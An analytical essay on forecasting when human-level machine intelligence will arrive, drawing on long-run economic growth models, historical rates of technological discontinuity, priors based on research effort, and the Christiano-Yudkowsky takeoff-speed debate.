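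The preferred model has also predicted growth poorly since 2000. It treated the doubling time at that point, about 15 years, as a stage in a slow change from 909 years under farming to 6.3 years under industry, which implied that growth would keep speeding up. Instead, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

### Roodman's model of a random history

Von Foerster's curve has no place for luck. A plague or an early invention can move the whole later path, and Roodman built a model that allows for this. It keeps the hyperbolic rule but adds a random shock at every moment:

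growth rate = s × size^B + constant + random shock

The constant covers influences such as depreciation that don't depend on the size of the economy. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before, so growth still reaches infinity at a finite date.

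Roodman then simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same Stone Age starting point. Their timing varied widely. In a set of 20, output reached infinity by 3000 BC in one history and still hadn't by AD 5000 in others. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When the simulations started from output in 2019 instead, the median date for infinity was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance of never reaching infinity was one in 10^69.

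That last number is a property of the equation and shouldn't reassure or alarm anyone. The range accounts for random shocks and uncertainty about the model's parameters, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. The time new ideas take to spread is enough to prevent it. In a version of the model where growth uses up natural resources, the boom turns into a collapse. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow explosively or shrink.

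The model also fails one of Roodman's own tests, in which he fitted it to the data before a given year and checked where the next observation fell among its predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90% of the simulated paths each time, and four observations since 1990 were unusually low. The model assumes that random shocks are independent of each other, so runs like these suggest that the Industrial Revolution was more than a series of chance rises above a smooth trend.

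Recent growth was already too slow to fit the model's date of 2047. With a B of 0.55, the formula for years left requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019 for output to become infinite in 2047. Output had grown by about 3.7% a year since 2000, which would put the date around 2069. The model gives the earlier date because it predicts growth from the size of the economy and treats the recent shortfall as temporary and due to chance. If growth stays near 3%, the model's date will move later by about half a year every year.

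A forecaster also has to decide which point on the curve corresponds to HLMI. The table applies the simple formula to Roodman's median.

| World growth rate | Years before infinity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 19 | 2028 |
| 30% a year | 7 | 2040 |
| 100% a year | 2.6 | 2044 |

If the first machines capable of all human work would push growth to 10%, the curve implies they will arrive in the late 2020s. If we assume only that they will exist by the time growth reaches 30%, they could arrive at any time up to 2040. Predicting their arrival from the long history of growth therefore still requires choosing a growth threshold.

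### Whether the old feedback is still running

The best argument for taking a hyperbola seriously is that it follows from fairly standard economics. In Roodman's example, an economy doubles its workers, buildings and skills, and also its technology, meaning how much output it gets from given inputs. Output rises fourfold. If people reinvest the same share of the larger output, every input next triples, and output rises ninefold. Growth speeds up because everybody can use the same idea at once, unlike a tractor.

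Older growth models avoided this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does. That assumption was convenient but unrealistic, since richer societies spend more on research. Bloom and colleagues found that ideas are getting harder to find, but this doesn't do much to prevent the result either. In Roodman's example economy, a steady level of output remains unstable unless that effect is about three times as strong as their data suggest.

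The strongest evidence on the other side is that growth in the richest countries has been steady. Output per person in the United States has risen by about 1.7% a year since 1820, with no clear acceleration. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that falling birth rates reconcile this with the longer history of accelerating growth. Growth sped up while extra output led to more people, who had more ideas. That feedback weakened once rising incomes no longer led families to have more children.

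High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) could restore the feedback between output and the number of workers, because a company can spend extra output on building more machine workers. This makes very fast growth after HLMI easier to believe, but it also undermines the use of the historical growth curve to predict when HLMI will arrive. If the feedback has stopped and only capable machines can restart it, the date depends on progress in AI, which can't be estimated from economic data about the year 1000.

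### Garfinkel's objections to the early data

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that growth was hyperbolic even before birth rates fell. The estimates for early periods are extremely weak. A well-known 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer used population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC that, as far as Garfinkel could tell, all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) calls the method behind all six population datasets it reviews "educated guess-work". Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled one of the most widely used datasets, said that they had "pulled numbers out of the sky", though "not often".

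Output figures don't provide a check independent of population figures. Roodman's starting value for output is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, the estimated cost of bare subsistence, and for most of history output grew little faster than population.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel at length, showed that the evidence for accelerating growth can depend on the population estimate for AD 1. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have meant 13,000-fold growth. Nobody believes population grew that much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is quite plausible, and the evidence for acceleration disappears.

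Garfinkel also estimated B from the population data up to 1700 and got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes the B of 1 in von Foerster's curve but includes zero, which means ordinary exponential growth. Roodman objected that any B above zero leads to infinity in finite time, so ruling out 1 doesn't rule out that kind of growth. Garfinkel put little weight on the result because the data are so poor.

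Garfinkel leans toward a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution, when some barrier to growth disappeared, rather than the smooth curve. If population determined the pace of new ideas, China should have been the most likely place for the revolution to start, since it had about 30 times as many people as Britain and similar technology. But China made little technical progress in the period. Most of the prominent economic historians Garfinkel had read also saw the revolution as a break with the past. They pointed to causes such as coal, high British wages and new institutions, none of which appears separately in a curve based on size.

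Some recent work on productivity supports the view that growth sped up in separate steps. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, it grows 2% at first and 1% once it reaches 200. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that this yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On this account, percentage growth tends to slow until something raises the yearly gain.

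Christiano objected that a model with three separate exponentials has more parameters than a hyperbola, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He added that it fits poorly after 1500, when the data are best and growth clearly accelerated over several centuries. Garfinkel replied that a change lasting a few hundred years would look much the same. Each seems right that the other's case is weak. *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth, which is about as strong a conclusion as the data can support.

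The dispute matters more for predicting when growth will speed up again than whether it will. Garfinkel thought that someone who was sure of the stepwise reading, and knew only that growth had jumped twice before, should still think at least one more jump more likely than not, but this estimate doesn't cover when the jump would come.

### How much warning to expect

The smooth and stepwise readings imply very different amounts of warning. On Roodman's curve, growth passes through every intermediate rate. It takes about 16 years to rise from 10% a year, which would already be unprecedented for the world as a whole, to 100%, when the economy doubles every year. Governments would therefore have years to debate the change as it happened.

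Hanson's account of past economic growth implies far less time. In 2008 he calculated that if the next change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling yearly within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Two years after that, it might have grown a millionfold. In an example from his earlier paper, the change first becomes noticeable in 2041, when growth is only 6% faster than before (4.24% instead of 4%, for instance). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040. A change as abrupt as the shift to farming would leave even less time.

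National statistics would be slow to show such a change, because the new kind of growth starts in a small sector. Suppose a sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year while everything else grows by 3%. At first it adds a tenth of a percentage point to total growth. It adds less than three points after five years and about nine after seven. After ten years, the whole economy is growing by about 45% a year. Data on the sector itself would show the doubling from the start.

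Hanson found a possible past example in the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Output later reached the same pace. AI companies are an obvious place to look for a similar example today, since Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year for several years. But Hanson notes that nearly all fast-growing sectors slow down before they make up much of the economy, so rapid growth in a sector is a weak signal until the sector is large.

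How to interpret ordinary growth now also depends on which reading is right. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that someone who believes in separate periods should expect slower growth than the smooth curve predicts until a new period begins, and possibly much faster growth after that. On the smooth reading, decades of growth at 3% or 4% are good evidence that a change is further off than 2047, but on the stepwise reading, growth would look like that until a few years before the change, whether it came in 2030 or 2130.

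## How often technologies jump ahead of their trends

If the next change in economic growth could come with only a few years' notice, forecasters need to know roughly how often technologies jump ahead of their trends. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent years collecting cases. Its results are the usual starting point, though they are less useful for predicting when HLMI will arrive than they look.

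### Converting a jump into years of progress

For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, researchers looked for inventions that might have caused sudden progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* puts the number of suggestions at around ninety. For the more promising ones, the researchers chose something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected past records of it. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. They then compared each new record with the trend before it:

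size of jump in years = (gain since the last record ÷ past gain per year) − years since the last record

Suppose progress had been two units a year, and the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but it took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts (2019) points out that, because the elapsed time is subtracted, a trend that stands still for a century and then catches up all at once doesn't count as a jump.

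AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is worth at least 100 years, so this one falls just short. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record was well outside any plausible continuation of it. This judgment is subjective, but some such filter is necessary. For example, two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 look like jumps of over a thousand years each, probably because so few records of earlier machines survive.

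The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of ten years or more. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, since one event can cause jumps in several trends.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
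| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
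| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

On average, a trend had about one large robust jump per thousand years. This average gives every trend equal weight, however long its record. If we pool all the years instead, the rate is about a fifth as high, because a few records cover thousands of years with hardly any data.

### Why some technologies jumped

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Explosives are rated by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, the best rating rose from 0.5 to 2, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons had a rating of about 4,500, or about 11 more doublings. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years, that jump equals about 5,600 years of progress, which is close to AI Impacts' figure. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists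 several possible reasons for the jump: physicists had only recently discovered fission, the US government spent the equivalent of $23 billion, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. Yet the bombs weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same power. HLMI has to be cheaper than human labor, so a jump in ability alone wouldn't be enough.

The size of a jump can depend heavily on what one measures. The telegraph's 2,085-year jump is for a message of 140 characters, and there was no jump for a long report. In 1858, the fastest ships took over a week to carry a message across the Atlantic. The new cable, which failed after about a month, carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. At that speed, a ship would still have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

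Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The highest temperature at which any material did this had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987, a new ceramic raised the record from around 30 degrees above absolute zero to over 90. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace noticed that 15 of the trends changed pace sharply, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should also consider shortening the doubling time.

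Other jumps happened when a steadily improving technology first became able to compete. Airplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic crossings until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. The jump to missiles had to be even larger, because a ballistic missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Grace points out that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump.

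Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a jump of ten years or more. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-labeling contest by a wide margin in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, although there were just two earlier years of results to compare it with. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. Two trends are too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth, but AlexNet shows that an advance can change a field without being a discontinuity.

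Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends tracked how well a product did its main job, and together they had only two jumps, neither of them large. HLMI is about overall performance and cost, so it most resembles the smoother trends.

### How much depends on the researchers' choices

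AI Impacts looked for cases where people already suspected a jump, so the group treats its rates as only a loose upper bound on how often technologies jump in general. It may also have missed jumps in trends it followed for only a short time, but this is probably a smaller problem.

The number of jumps also depends on the curve used for the past trend. AI Impacts normally assumed that progress was linear or exponential. On that assumption, the size of the British navy's largest warships jumped ahead of its trend 11 times by one measure and six times by another between 1637 and 1876. But the ships' growth was closer to hyperbolic, and there are no jumps by either measure against a hyperbolic trend.

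The same change shrinks the jump made by the Great Eastern, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any before it, from about 400 years to 11 or 13. The jump looks this small because the better-fitting curve, a hyperbola, predicts ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, so no ship in 1858 could have been much more than a decade ahead of it. The ship was still remarkable, since it took shipbuilders about forty years to produce one that was larger by many measures.

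In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere estimated the same ship's jump at about 40 years, the time until somebody built a longer one in 1899. Nobody could have calculated that in 1858, so it is less relevant to forecasting than AI Impacts' comparison with the past.

Sempere also looked at the fastest trips around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if progress means hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the time counts equally. The second measure makes more sense here, because a straight line through the travel times would soon have fallen below zero.

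A measure that starts at zero can't show whether a technology has jumped ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a brand of scooter, whose numbers went from zero to one on the first day of production. That counts as infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. The number of machines that can do every human job will also go from zero to one, whether HLMI arrives suddenly or after decades of steady improvement, so only jumps in the abilities that lead up to it are worth asking about.

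### Fifty technologies from a list

To avoid the selection problem, Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors weren't looking for sudden progress. Of these, 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't, based mostly on Wikipedia articles and Sempere's judgment instead of data. This method is less rigorous than AI Impacts', but it can include technologies that nobody has measured.

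Twelve of the jumps seemed big. Sempere guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four out of 50, or roughly 10% after rounding up. The big jumps came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. That suggests a chance of about 1% a year. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives a chance of 0.1% a year for a technology about which nothing else is known.

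This matches AI Impacts' figure exactly, but the match is weak evidence. Sempere's sample should have a lower rate, because AI Impacts searched for jumps. The guess that a third would pass also resembles AI Impacts' finding that 32% of its trends had a large robust jump. The average wait leaves out every technology that has not yet jumped, so the true chance per year is probably lower.

A member of AI Impacts checked the overlap between the two collections and found that the group had studied eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere considered seven of these plausible cases of a big jump, and AI Impacts had confirmed jumps in three of the eight. That is consistent with the guess of one third, though eight cases is a small sample.

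Another reader thought the distinction between gradual and sudden progress was close to useless, since any invention looks continuous in hindsight to someone who searches enough archives. This reader thought it mattered more whether an advance caught other people unprepared. European ships may have improved gradually, but the Aztecs were still unprepared for them. This is a good argument about the consequences of AI, and governments should probably think about AI in those terms. It doesn't help predict when HLMI will arrive, because that depends on when machines can do the work, whether or not anyone expects it.

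For AI, Sempere raised the estimates to a 30% chance that a large robust jump will ever happen and, if one will, a 2% chance of it happening each year. Sempere says this adjustment wasn't principled. Together, the two estimates imply about a 5.5% chance of such a jump in the next ten years.

### Why years are an awkward unit for AI

A hundred years of progress in a slow field can be a smaller improvement than a few months of progress in a fast one. The superconductor of 1987 was 140 years ahead of its trend, but it only tripled the record temperature. If the time horizon of the best AI doubles every 3.6 months, it triples in less than six months. To be ten years ahead of that trend, a model would need a 33-doubling jump in time horizon, an increase of about ten-billion-fold.

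AI probably won't have even a moderate discontinuity, by AI Impacts' definition, while progress is this fast. This isn't reassuring, because a jump worth 20 months of progress would take AI from tasks that take people a week to tasks that take them a year.

Readers of Sempere's post made a similar calculation about spending. If a government had secretly spent a trillion dollars on AI over five years, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million, it would have spent ten thousand times as much as any of them. But AI projects were growing so quickly that this would have put the government slightly less than four years ahead.

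A forecaster therefore needs to know how often technologies jump one to four years ahead of their trends, but neither collection was designed to measure this. Grace lists the distribution of smaller steps as a question for future work.

### The leap of Claude Mythos Preview

The best recent candidate for a jump in AI is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic rates its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes many internal tests. The company's best score had been rising in nearly a straight line, and Mythos Preview scored above that line. When Anthropic fitted one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, the second was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the first line ended.

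The highest figure is the least reliable because it comes from ending the first line at Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leader, which makes the new slope depend on a single two-month step. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later, the slope would have been half as steep. The distance from the old trend is a safer measure. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rises 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months.

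Even that is uncertain, because Anthropic had few tests hard enough for the model, and it warns that a different reasonable selection of tests could have made the lead look larger or smaller. METR also had few tests that were hard enough when it measured the model's time horizon.

The leap seemed largest in computer security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks and found Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. *How good is Mythos?* also pooled security tests but found a median lead of less than a month. Its strongest evidence was the CyberGym benchmark, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

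Epoch AI's estimate seems more trustworthy. Epoch suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, in which case a better model could score only slightly higher, and Epoch's index includes newer tests that are still hard. Some of the early comparisons with GPT-5.5 also used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

Results outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. In April, the number of publicly recorded serious software flaws among 21 large organizations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million worth of free use, so people were searching much harder than before. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, learned of only one new flaw from Mythos Preview, and it was minor.

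Anthropic interviewed the people who built Mythos Preview and concluded that its lead came from advances by human researchers, which the company won't describe in public. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thinks the model was ahead because it is larger, and adds that Anthropic probably waited longer than usual before testing it.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after the announcement, was almost exactly on the earlier trend line. That fits the explanation based on size, but it also fits a real research advance that hadn't yet been applied to the smaller models. If the jump came from building an unusually large model, the company got some of its future progress early and its later models may fall back to the trend, whereas a new method can be used in every later model, so the lead could last. The next model in the smaller series didn't settle the question, since Anthropic (2026)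 reported in late May that Opus 4.8 hadn't overtaken Mythos Preview either.

If the lead lasts, forecast dates move about five to seven months earlier; otherwise they don't change. A lasting change in the rate of progress can easily move them further. On Epoch AI's index, reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with six for other models. After two years, the difference adds up to 16 points, more than a year of progress even at the faster rate.

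### Dating an arrival that needs no warning

If HLMI could arrive in any year regardless of the trends, a forecaster can still estimate the chance from how long people have been trying to build it. Tom Davidson developed this idea, called "semi-informative priors", in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. The report is about AGI, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. AGI is an easier target than HLMI because it leaves out physical work.

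The method treats every year since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, as a trial that could have succeeded. Nobody knows the chance of success in each trial. The forecaster starts with a guess and lowers it after every failure:

chance of success next year = 1 / (N + n/v)

The chance in the very first year was 1/N, and n is the number of years without success since then. The last input, v, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson prefers a value of 0.5 to 1, and the choice makes little difference if the first-year chance is small. With v equal to 1, the chance of failing next year is (N + n − 1)/(N + n), and the chance of failing the year after is (N + n)/(N + n + 1). When we multiply these fractions together, nearly everything cancels, which leaves:

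chance of success within k years = k / (N + n + k − 1)

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a version of this method to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace's rule starts with a first-year chance of 1 in 2, so N is 2. After 70 years without success, as of 2026, the rule gives a 10/81 chance of success in the next ten years, or about 12%. If the first-year chance were 1 in 300 instead, the ten-year chance would be 10/379, or about 2.6%.

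| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years | Years until even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 12% | 71 |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 120 | 7.8% | 119 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 5.6% | 169 |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 2.6% | 369 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 0.9% | 1,069 |

Every row uses the same 70 years of failure, so the rows differ only because of their starting guesses. For someone who started with a yearly chance of 1 in 300, those failures lower it only to 1 in 370. The lack of success so far is therefore weak evidence against success soon, unless people had good reason to expect success quickly.

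Laplace's starting guess is hard to defend. With one-year trials, it implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also changes with the length of a trial, to 83% for two-year trials and 99% for one-month trials.

Davidson looked for a better starting point in comparable efforts. Eleven major achievements of science and engineering took a median of 75 years. A typical well-known mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. Technologies that transform work and society are so rare that the annual chance of AGI should be below 1 in 130. Davidson settled on an annual chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300, but considered all of these arguments fairly weak.

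A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an introduction to the method, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at AGI, let alone give it a probability. A partial answer is that a first-year chance of 1 in 300 is equivalent to saying in 1956 that AGI had even odds of arriving within 299 years. People can at least argue about that statement, even if they have little to base it on.

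Davidson also defined trials by growth in research effort or in the computing power used to train AI. Both were growing so fast that the coming years would contain an unusually large number of trials. The central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with trials defined by calendar year, 8% by research effort and 15% by computing power. Averaging over these and other choices gave 8%, and other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

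The method's biggest weakness is that it ignores how close AI already is to AGI. Its estimate for 2026 would be the same even if the best systems could barely do arithmetic. In 2021, Davidson thought this made the near-term estimates too high, because AI was still far from AGI. Now that AI can complete a week's worth of programming, it probably makes them too low.

### What the rate of jumps adds to a date

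A forecaster can treat the rate of large jumps as a hazard rate and add it to a trend forecast. At 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one large jump in ten years is 1%. With Sempere's adjusted figures for AI, it is 5.5%. If the trend alone gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2036, the 5.5% figure raises that to only about 53%, even if any large jump would be enough to reach HLMI. Uncertainty about the doubling time affects the forecast far more.

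Grace also reports a much higher number for a different quantity, the share of a trend's total progress that came from large robust jumps, which averaged 14%. If a trend gains one unit a year for 86 years and then 14 units in a single year, the jump takes up only one year in 87 but covers 14% of the levels between the start and the end. If HLMI corresponds to some level on a trend like that, the chance that a jump carries the trend past it is about one in seven. Because AI Impacts chose trends that looked sudden, the 14% figure is probably too high for technology in general.

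The 14% figure is a better guide to whether HLMI will come as a surprise, and the yearly rate to when, but neither helps much in choosing between 2030 and 2040. Someone in 1950 trying to predict when missiles would cross the Atlantic would have learned more from how quickly the range of rockets was growing than from how often technologies jump.

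## Whether a gradual build-up must come first

Missiles gained range for years before one could cross an ocean, so people who followed rockets had some warning. If a series of weaker but valuable machines also has to come before HLMI, and would noticeably speed up economic growth, then growth at its usual rate is a sign that HLMI isn't about to arrive. Paul Christiano has made the best-known case for expecting such a build-up. His main opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has long warned that AI could kill everyone and thinks this could happen with little economic warning.

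### Christiano's argument and his test

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano reasons that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as big an impact. He therefore expects someone to build the worse version first, and that version to transform the world before the better one exists.

The profit motive makes a gradual build-up more plausible. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have spent half as much on a less powerful AI that could still transform the world, and made enormous profits over those six months. When many well-funded companies are looking for such opportunities, none is likely to find a huge gain that the others have missed.

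On this view, leaps happen mostly where few people have been trying. Christiano explains the success of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, by noting that individual programmers had built most earlier Go programs before a large laboratory took up the problem. He still thinks the leap was worth only a few years of progress. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his argument, which he thinks otherwise has a great historical record. The rarity of large jumps in the collections by AI Impacts and Sempere gives his argument some support.

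Christiano expects a "slow takeoff", which he defines as world output doubling over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate, so this is slow only compared with what Yudkowsky expects. In Nick Bostrom's terms, as AI Impacts summarizes them, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticizes part of Christiano's argument and notes that his scenario is still much faster than any mainstream view.

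### Why the test is not a four-year countdown

The four-year interval can include years of ordinary growth, so output could begin to double within a year before the end of 2030 and still pass the test, even if growth has been ordinary so far. Suppose output grows by 3% a year for three years and by 83% in the fourth. It doubles over the four years, since 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.83 is about 2. Output could then double again in the fifth year and still pass the test. Growth of 83% would be obvious, but it would give about one year of warning instead of four.

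To conclude that HLMI isn't imminent, a forecaster needs Christiano's broader claim that AI's usefulness rises smoothly through all the levels in between. The amount of warning then depends on how quickly AI passes through those levels. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Tom Davidson's model predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. The review describes this rise as continuous but very steep.

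Some build-up is more likely because the definition of HLMI includes physical work. An AI that could do all office work would probably be on sale for a while before engineers had built machines that could also wire a house or operate on a patient. So someone who expects no warning before AGI could still expect some before HLMI.

### Chimpanzees and chain reactions

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the argument after Yudkowsky answered *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage. Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human intelligence. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Evolution produced this difference with fairly few genetic changes, and a brain selected for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals could also build nuclear reactors. Some small changes in design can therefore bring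 many abilities at once.

Christiano called this the best argument for a sudden takeoff but thought it was weak. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so chimpanzees are weak evidence of what a slightly worse mind could do if somebody had designed it to be useful. AI companies do design for usefulness, so if general intelligence is valuable, they will build it in as early as they can, even in a slow or expensive form.

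Yudkowsky replied that this shows only that AI *might* develop differently from human intelligence. That is a fair logical point, but events since 2021 look more like Christiano's picture. Companies have sold language models with broad, uneven abilities for years, and the models became valuable long before they could do everything a person can. Yudkowsky had already allowed that AI might learn many shallow skills from huge amounts of data, and even earn a lot of money, before anyone found the deeper kind of generality that humans have. The success of today's models therefore doesn't show whether that step still lies ahead.

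Yudkowsky also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. Its multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation:

neutrons after n generations = starting number × (multiplication factor)^n

If a nuclear reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, about 370 neutrons remain after 1,000 generations, and practically none after 10,000. If the factor is 1.001, there are about 2,700 after 1,000 generations and 22 million after 10,000. A tiny difference in design can therefore determine whether a reaction dies out or explodes. Yudkowsky expects something similar once AI can improve AI, so systems that are mediocre at improving AI might appear only a month, or even an hour, before excellent ones.

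Christiano answered that if some AI could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier there would have been one that could do it in a month, so the slower explosion would have come first. The arithmetic of chain reactions partly supports this reply. If each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times as large as the last, their number takes almost 700 generations to double. A reaction just past the threshold is fast only because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. In AI research, a generation is a round of experiments and training, which can take months, so AI could cross a sharp threshold and still improve slowly at first.

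The deeper disagreement is about whether the approach that leads to AGI will attract heavy investment beforehand. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers' airplane and the first nuclear reactor were small projects outside the main areas of spending on transport and weapons. If the approach that leads to AGI is similarly neglected, trillions of dollars spent on other kinds of AI won't prevent a surprise. Christiano doubts that anything so valuable would stay neglected. Their views are hard to test in advance because nobody can list the ideas that everyone has overlooked.

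### Experts who were surprised

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky, argues that people won't agree that AGI is close until it has almost arrived. The title refers to a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke began to fill a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works because it lets people leave without looking foolish. He expects AI to produce many warning signs, but none that will make it as socially safe to react.

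Even people about to make a breakthrough have misjudged how close they were. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project would have had even less chance of predicting these breakthroughs.

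Yudkowsky thinks experts misjudge the remaining work because they estimate how hard it would be with their present tools. He asked how long it took for the best work in the neural network field to become something one graduate student could do in a week, and the most common answer was five years.

He once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said a robot couldn't unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said AI wouldn't reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was 50% to 60%, and a paper submitted within about six weeks reported up to 70%.

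A more recent parallel comes from July 2025, when a mathematician quoted by Willison (2025) asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." The mathematician was more careful than Wright or Fermi, adding that the obstacles might soon fall. Fourteen months later, AI solved another of the Millennium Prize Problems, the seven famous questions in mathematics that include the Riemann hypothesis, as Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

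These cases can't show how often experts are wrong, because Yudkowsky chose cases where they were wrong. He accepts that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. If experts are as likely to say it two years before an event as fifty years before, the statement is no evidence of how far off the event is. That is a good reason to ignore confident claims that HLMI is far off, but it doesn't make an early arrival more likely.

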